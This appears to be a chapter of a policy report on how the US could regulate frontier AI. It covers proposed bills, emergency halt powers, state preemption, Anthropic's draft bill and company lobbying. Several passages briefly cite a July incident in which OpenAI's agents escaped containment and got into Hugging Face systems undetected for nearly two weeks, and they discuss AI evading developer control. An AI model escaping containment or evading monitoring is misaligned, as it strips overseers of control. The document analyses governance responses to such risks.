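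The most common doubt about restraint is how long it can last. H.F., a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had imagined a world that stopped anyone from building advanced AI for more than 10,000 years. In January 2024, after arguing with commenters, H.F. gave up on permanently stalling technology and began to question even a long pause. Bostrom's conjecture is also about what people will eventually do, so it is consistent with a delay of several decades, which could be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

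### Limits that grew stricter

The Montreal Protocol originally required a 50 percent cut in CFCs. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Restrictions on biological weapons tightened more slowly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war, and countries did not agree to ban possession until 1972.

Nuclear limits also tightened in stages. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret nuclear program in Iraq, a treaty member, inspectors gained the right to ask for much wider access. China moved from guidelines on edited embryos to criminal penalties after the He case. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have imposed nearly all its nuclear limits at once, and it was never adopted. Rules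 on recombinant DNA loosened in stages after an initial pause because the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared.

Someone who wants a ban on AI therefore needn't treat a weaker law as a defeat. But waiting for rules to tighten is risky. Governments had time to respond to the ozone hole, Iraq's weapons program and He Jiankui's gene-edited twins, but they might not have time to respond to the first disaster with superintelligence.

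A law can also be written so that it is easier to tighten later. The Montreal Protocol requires regular scientific reviews, and its members can speed up cuts to the chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. A limit on AI training would need a similar process to keep up with better algorithms.

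## What a US federal AI agency could do

The United States has no federal AI safety law yet. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, but companies choose whether to cooperate. The Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Congress has never formally authorized CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A president could therefore probably close it without a vote in Congress.

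Members of both parties want a regulator with legal powers, but they disagree about which powers it should have. A regulator that can stop a training run would be very different from one that only collects reports.

### Five powers a regulator could have

A regulator's possible powers form a rough ladder, from the least intrusive to the most:

1. **Require disclosure.** Companies publish safety plans and report accidents.
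2. **Require audits.** Outsiders check whether companies follow those plans, and perhaps whether the plans are good enough.
3. **Block a release.** A company can't offer a model to customers until it has met some condition, such as getting a license.
4. **Order corrections.** The agency can make a company fix a particular problem.
5. **Halt development.** The agency can stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

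Power over releases would not have prevented July's escape by OpenAI's agents, because the company was still testing them. People who mainly fear losing control of AI therefore have most reason to care about the strongest powers a regulator could have, those over development itself. The Sanders-Casar bill would give its proposed department such powers, but most other plans in Congress would give a regulator less authority.

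| Plan | Place in government | What it covers | Highest power | State laws it would block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Audits | Laws on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Audits, plus a halt in emergencies | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
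| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Advanced AI that could cause catastrophic harm | Emergency shutdown | None announced |
| Senator Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | AI capable of catastrophic harm | Blocking a release until auditors have checked the safeguards | None announced |
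| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Department of Energy | Systems above a compute threshold | Blocking a release if the developer won't cooperate | None |

The two plans that would block releases differ in what a developer must do before releasing a model. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing program, but could release its model even if the results were alarming. Testing would be a first step, since the department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent auditors to verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a model, MeriTalk reported. Her plan is close to licensing, with auditors doing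 much of the checking.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

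The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) puts developers into three tiers, and those in each tier have all the duties of the tier below. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan based the bill on the frontier AI section of their earlier Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, after that draft was heavily criticized.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
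|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report quarterly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

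The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The verification organization checks whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines by comparing costs and benefits. If a model has anticipated benefits $B$ and a probability $p$ of causing damage $D$, the company has done enough when, roughly,

$$B > p \times D$$

For example, a hypothetical model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $1 billion. This is a sensible way to judge many products, but if $D$ includes human extinction, the result depends almost entirely on $p$, which nobody knows how to measure. A company that expected its model to cure diseases could also claim a very large $B$.

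When the verification organization recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. Lying about this would bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill's list of finable offenses doesn't include failing to make the correction, so a company could apparently promise one in good faith and later abandon it without being fined. The under secretary's rules might prevent this, since the bill requires them to specify when corrective action is mandatory.

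The duty to report incidents wouldn't have helped much in July either. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing. A verification organization might have found the weak monitoring beforehand, so the July incident supports audits more than incident reports.

Only an emergency order could force a company to stop. The Secretary of Commerce could issue one if developing, releasing or internally using a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe, for this purpose, is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property, through weapons assistance, an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or an AI evading control. The process would go like this:

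1. The secretary makes a preliminary judgment and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. If the secretary makes a full written finding of imminent risk, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days.
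4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

A company that broke an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could get 10 years in prison. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Judges could review a provisional order only if the company brought a constitutional claim, and a final order would stay in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspended it.

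The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favorable analysis, calls this emergency authority unique. The authority can halt development, but it is poorly suited to a general pause. Each order has to name a developer and its models, so stopping all frontier development would take a separate order for every company, backed by evidence about each one's models. The risk must also be "present or impending", so a secretary who expected superintelligence to be lethal in five years couldn't use this power to stop companies from working toward it now.

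The bill would also limit the government's power by making its emergency section the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to June 2026, when the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that the incident showed the need for a transparent and legally sound process. An administration could still avoid the emergency section by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

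### Developers that the bill would miss

The under secretary could raise the bill's $10^{26}$-operation threshold but never lower it. The bill says to take better algorithms into account, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Suppose a model takes $10^{27}$ operations to train today. If efficiency triples each year, the rate in the MIRI treaty draft, an equally capable model would fall below the threshold in about two years, or in about seven months at the fastest rate in Barnett's review. A company that had trained only models like this would not count as a frontier developer, so even an emergency order couldn't apply to it.

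The revenue tests leave a different gap. A laboratory could raise $20 billion from investors and try to build superintelligence before selling anything. With less than $50 million in revenue, it would not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or report on internal risks. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would have to publish a report only if it released a model. The sponsors wanted to spare small companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the spending test alone would do that. Congress could close the gap by dropping the revenue tests.

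Employees might notice problems that auditors miss, but the bill gives them no protected way to report violations. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes this omission. The group also objects to how the bill treats state laws.

### The fight over state laws

Several states already regulate frontier AI. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Companies would prefer one set of rules, but many state officials don't trust Congress to write good ones. This dispute over whether federal law should override state law has probably delayed federal legislation more than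 any disagreement about audits.

For three years, the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on developing AI models, but states could still have regulated what happened once a model was in use. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They warned that the industry would "weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also covered an advertising campaign against the freeze in Trahan's home state.

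The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly. States could keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection and their own use of AI, but couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that the change had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft.

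Even so, the states would lose the laws that matter most for superintelligence. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It is less certain that the bill would preempt all three, because California could argue that obligations already in force aren't "new". Preemption would begin as soon as the president signed the bill, but companies would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. If courts agreed that the bill blocked California's law, the public could have less protection during that year than it has now.

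In November, Trahan released a revised outline that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let states keep more protective laws, so federal rules would be a minimum. Keeping those laws would make the bill much easier for Democrats to support but would give up what many Republicans and companies hoped to gain from it. Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican sponsor of the original draft, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws.

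The White House wants even less state regulation. It says states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In February it called a Utah bill "unfixable", even though a Republican, Doug Fiefia, had written it. The bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, failed in the Utah Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, so Republican voters in at least one Utah district evidently didn't punish him for wanting to regulate AI.

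### Whether Congress will create a regulator

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and its sponsors will have to start again in January if it doesn't pass by then. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, Crowell & Moring reports. A different bipartisan group has its own plan. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). (Senator Mark Warner of Virginia uses the same name for a separate proposal, in which NIST would lead the testing of AI models.)

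The number of plans is a sign of interest, but it also gives committees reason to fight over which of them would oversee the regulator. A regulator in the Energy Department would answer to different committees from one in Commerce or Homeland Security. The House Science Committee (2026) has written text that would put a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

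Democrats don't agree among themselves either. In June, Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the Great American AI Act draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Their objections may weaken now that Trahan has changed her position on state laws.

The larger obstacle is Trump's veto. Overriding it would take as many votes for a regulator as for a ban. But unlike a ban, a regulator might not need an override, because Trump wants to displace state AI laws and can't reliably do that by executive order. He needs Congress to pass a statute. Several of the largest AI companies have also accepted outside auditors in their voluntary accord with him, so a law requiring audits would add little to what they have promised. He might sign a bill that combined modest federal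 rules with broad preemption, though Democrats would then have to decide whether the rules were worth losing the state laws.

Congress could also attach a regulator to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defense bill. When he vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, Congress overrode the veto within days, with support from many Republicans. Attaching a regulator this way might work for audits, but it is hard to imagine it working for licensing.

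For now Trump has chosen arrangements that can't compel anyone. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, if the models pass a classified test of cyber ability. It expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). In October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also has no statute behind it. These arrangements let Trump say he is already dealing with the problem, but they could also make a future regulator easier to set up, because officials would already have some experience of testing the models.

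As a rough guess, Congress has a one in three chance of enacting mandatory audits for frontier developers before January 2029, and less than a one in ten chance of requiring approval before release. The odds would improve a lot after a serious accident, and they would also improve in 2029 under a president who wanted a regulator. A ban would also need a much bigger change in the Senate.

### Money, staff and time

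The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. CAISI's predecessor got up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "very large" developer spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of at least $3.3 billion a year. CAISI's whole budget would be about 3 percent of that minimum, and it would have several such companies to watch.

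*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, points out that the office exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints an under secretary. That official would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, license the verification organizations, handle incident reports and decide which changes to a model call for a new risk assessment. The bill authorizes no budget, and it lets the under secretary charge only enough in fees to cover the cost of registering companies.

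Hiring would be difficult even with a proper budget. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. The bill has no special rules on pay. The work is also getting harder. Nat Purser, who works on audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

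Verification organizations are supposed to supply some of the missing expertise, but hardly any exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government will have to do the checking itself until a private market develops. The FRONTIER Act would instead give the largest companies a year to hire a verification organization, starting when the under secretary licenses one that has room for a client. If no organization qualified, the companies would never have to hire one.

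How quickly a new agency can act depends heavily on the staff, money and public support it starts with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened about three months after Congress created it in October 1974, because it inherited staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Transportation Security Administration had urgent public support and a lot of money, and took a year after the attacks of September 2001 to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open until a year later, and its main mortgage rules didn't take effect until January 2014.

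An AI regulator built around CAISI would start with some staff, but far fewer than the nuclear commission had. Suppose that the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027 and officials met every deadline:

- The main rules would be ready by the end of December 2027.
- Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors by July 2028.
- If the first verification organization got its license in July 2028, the largest companies would have until July 2029 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until the end of that year.

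Agencies often miss such deadlines because they have to publish a draft, take public comments and answer them before a rule is final. If Amodei's September warning about AI agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months is roughly right, most of this system would be in place too late for the first emergency. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect immediately, but the secretary would have few experts to advise on when to use it.

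### Judges and presidents

Companies would challenge an agency's decisions in court, and they now have a better chance of winning. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means.

Suppose the Commerce Department suspended a training run because the model might escape human control within a year. The developer would argue that a danger a year away isn't "impending", and the judge would owe the department no deference on what the word means. But the court could reject the department's technical findings, such as what its tests revealed, only if the department's reasoning was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Congress can avoid some disputes by expressly leaving a question to the agency, which *Loper Bright* allows. The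 FRONTIER Act does this by requiring the under secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic importance. A regulator with power over disclosure and audits therefore couldn't reinterpret its law after a frightening incident and order a halt to AI development. For the agency to have that power in an emergency, Congress would have to put it in the law beforehand.

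To keep regulators independent of the president, Congress has often put them under commissions whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president may dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without claiming either. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case, and at the hearing in December 2025 most of the justices seemed inclined to side with him. Congress therefore could not safely rely on these protections to keep an AI commission independent.

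None of the plans in the table depends on such protection, because all of them use ordinary departments whose heads the president can dismiss. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would therefore depend on the president's willingness to use it. A president who feared superintelligence could have a secretary suspend a dangerous project within a day. The bill requires a verification organization that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but under a president who didn't share that fear, the secretary could choose not to act. The bill requires Congress to be notified of every emergency order within three days, but not of warnings the secretary ignores.

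## What AI companies propose for their own regulation

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Most of the bills now in Congress would do less than Altman proposed.

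Altman risked little by making the request, since Congress was not close to passing such a law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that California's legislature passed in 2024, and said that such rules were a job for the federal government. In March 2025 the company asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

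Anthropic's lobbyists urged members of Congress to vote against a Trump-backed bill that would have blocked state AI laws, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. Dario Amodei called the proposed ten-year freeze on those laws "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, but at that point he wanted only a disclosure standard from Congress. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the disclosure law that California later adopted, it said it would still prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

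Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block or reverse a release. He explained that he had earlier feared lawmakers would miss the real risks if they wrote rules too soon, but the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model convinced him that the risks had arrived. He also wrote that Trump's executive order, which relies on voluntary testing, should go further, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

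### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft represented the company's June proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test is better than the FRONTIER Act's tests in one respect, because it would cover a well-funded laboratory that had nothing to sell yet. The framework would require these developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce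 Department.

CNA reported that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so Anthropic's draft is no weaker in that respect. But the causes in Anthropic's draft don't include automated AI research, one of the four dangers Amodei named in June, so the government couldn't block a model just because it could design its own successor.

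July's attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than that. Commerce could have argued that OpenAI's agents were about to do something worse, but this would have been hard to prove. The draft would at least have required OpenAI to report the attack, because developers would have to disclose whenever a model broke containment and got into outside systems. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, pointed this out in a reply to critics that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

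Even with proof of such a risk, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but the bill would not require the judge to consider the danger to everyone else. Mowshowitz included Calvin's comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model first and defend the order in court afterward.

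Anthropic has good reason to be wary of giving officials this power. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon work in February. Export restrictions in June then led the company to suspend two of its models for almost three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, conceded that limiting emergency powers might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch. A judge would protect a company from a president with a grudge, but would be no help if a president ignored a real danger, because the judge couldn't act until Commerce asked.

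The evaluators who check each developer would only have to register with Commerce. They could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But a fixed fee doesn't make an evaluator independent, because the developer still decides whom to hire next. Bullock expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, though he thinks the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. Still, if Commerce learned about a model mainly from evaluators the developer had chosen, it might struggle to collect the evidence a judge would demand.

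The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Calvin read one clause as preventing states from suspending a model to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. If he's right, the clause could undercut lawsuits like those eight states brought against OpenAI that month. In June, Anthropic had said states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and the draft was weaker than the law Anthropic had described. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic told lawmakers the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

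### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It has five parts:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
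3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
5. The government can stop a company from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability until its safeguards have caught up.

The outline differs from the October draft on nearly every point that critics had attacked.

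| Issue | June 2026 proposals | October draft bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent catastrophe from three causes | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capabilities |
| Who blocks it | The government | A judge, at Commerce's request | The government, through an administrative process |
| Evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies it authorizes and inspects | Registered but unlicensed | A government agency, or private bodies it licenses |
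| State laws | Preempted only by a rigorous federal law | Partly preempted | Mostly free to go further than federal law |
| AI that builds AI | Mandatory testing | No specific limit | A waiting period |

The waiting period is the newest idea of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Suppose that a company takes $c$ days to build each model with help from the previous one, and that no work on the next model happens during a wait of $w$ days. Progress then continues at a fraction of its former speed:

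$$\frac{c}{c+w}$$

| Time to build each model | Speed with a 14-day wait | Speed with a 60-day wait | Speed with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 96% | 86% | 80% |
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 14 days | 50% | 19% | 13% |

The rule would barely affect a company that builds one model a year, but if AI had cut the job to two weeks, the rule would slow the company by more than 80 percent. In practice the effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait.

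If AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would still allow about four generations a year, and the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. This supports an objection from Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, that nothing in the outline would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him and several other critics.

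Anthropic has begun its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year. Safety research is exempt, but a better way to train or monitor a model can be useful for both safety and capability, so someone at the company will have to decide which projects count as safety research.

The fifth principle could slow development more than the waiting period. If safeguards stopped improving, training would have to stop too, which would effectively be a pause. The principle's value depends on whether anyone can measure danger well enough to set the limits. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that nobody can yet, and that companies would keep developing AI dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

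### Whether Anthropic's lobbying contradicts the outline

Bullock praised the November essay on the day it came out, but wrote that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". By his account, the company had used its influence in Washington to support only one federal bill, the October draft, which included none of what the essay describes. He did not believe the company had written a weak bill by accident. He said its lobbying was consistent with wanting to race toward self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible. He predicted it would keep opposing strong bills, but said he would love to be wrong.

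Anthropic had come closest to answering six weeks earlier, in Cimino's reply about the draft. He wrote that the text didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legislative language. He defended requiring a court order as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised proposals on stricter incident reporting, on companies that shop around for lenient evaluators, and on how the government could adjust the pace of the whole industry.

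The November outline fulfills part of that promise, so the draft may have been only an opening offer. But the draft's newness doesn't excuse all of its weaknesses, because Amodei had called for government-authorized evaluators in June and his lobbyists left them out four months later. Anthropic has not yet turned the outline into a bill. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei did name three bills on chip exports to China he wants Congress to pass.

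Bullock overstates his case when he says that everything in Anthropic's lobbying record fits a race with minimal oversight. Anthropic fought the 2025 attempt to block state laws and supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, which a company seeking minimal oversight would be unlikely to do. But none of those disclosure laws lets a state stop Anthropic from training a model. The company has supported rules that expose its work to scrutiny more readily than rules that could halt it.

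### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, published in June 2026, would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate every frontier model before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, which is thin. The institute also questioned OpenAI's plan to rely on private assessors, who mostly don't exist yet. It suggested that the government might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to check.

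On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules can still leave the final decision to the company, as the mandatory June test did. In 2023, Altman wanted an agency that could refuse a license. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political network that wants light regulation, so senators could reasonably question which position to take seriously.

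Google's position is less clear. It has asked for federal law to replace state rules on frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supports a "FINRA for AI", according to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks opposes the idea and says it is another name for government testing and approval before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

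Meta has been the most resistant to regulation of the large developers. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Its owner, Elon Musk, had supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it, and he answered Amodei's September call for a slower pace with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply did not endorse a particular policy. Altman made a more specific promise in his reply, to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

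Industry groups often object to rules that individual companies have publicly welcomed. NetChoice, a trade group whose members have included Google and Meta, warned that the mandatory audits in June's House draft could endanger developers' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that broke its promise would risk harm to its reputation and its relations with the president, but no legal penalty.

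InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public would be in danger if even one company retreated from its voluntary commitments. Companies already appear to be falling short on a related promise. Mowshowitz reports that they have let outside evaluators in but have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. These companies volunteered, and Meta or xAI might do less.

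The accord could still make a law easier to pass, since signatories would look foolish if they claimed that external auditing was impossible. But it could also make a law look unnecessary, since Trump has presented self-policing as the alternative to regulation. A company hoping to avoid binding rules would want this kind of agreement.

### Why companies ask to be regulated

Companies that might lose money from regulation have at least four possible reasons to ask for it, and each would lead to different behavior.

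| Main motive | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Real concern about the danger | Support binding limits on its own training, even in a bill that leaves state laws alone |
| A single national rule | Insist on preemption, and oppose a bill that lets states go further |
| Protection from smaller rivals | Support costly rules that also cover small developers |
| Avoiding something stricter | Offer a weaker bill when a stronger one gains support |

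Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking protection from smaller rivals. According to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, he now says its lobbyists want to regulate any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, while the leading models take about $10^{27}$. He said a startup that adapted a freely available model above the $10^{25}$ threshold would "presumably" face the full set of rules. Anthropic's framework, however, would exempt a startup unless it earned $500 million or spent $1 billion a year. Sacks has a strong point if Anthropic has dropped those size tests from the draft, but otherwise his example fails.

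A different commercial motive is harder to rule out. A general slowdown could help any large company that feared being overtaken, and Amodei's November essay followed Google's run of new models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that the auditors would come from a movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Strict licensing and conflict-of-interest rules would largely deal with that problem, which is one more reason to worry that the October draft lacks them.

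The wish for a single national rule explains OpenAI's requests in 2025 quite well. It also explains Anthropic's October draft, but it doesn't explain the company's campaign that year against federal preemption or Amodei's statement in November that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

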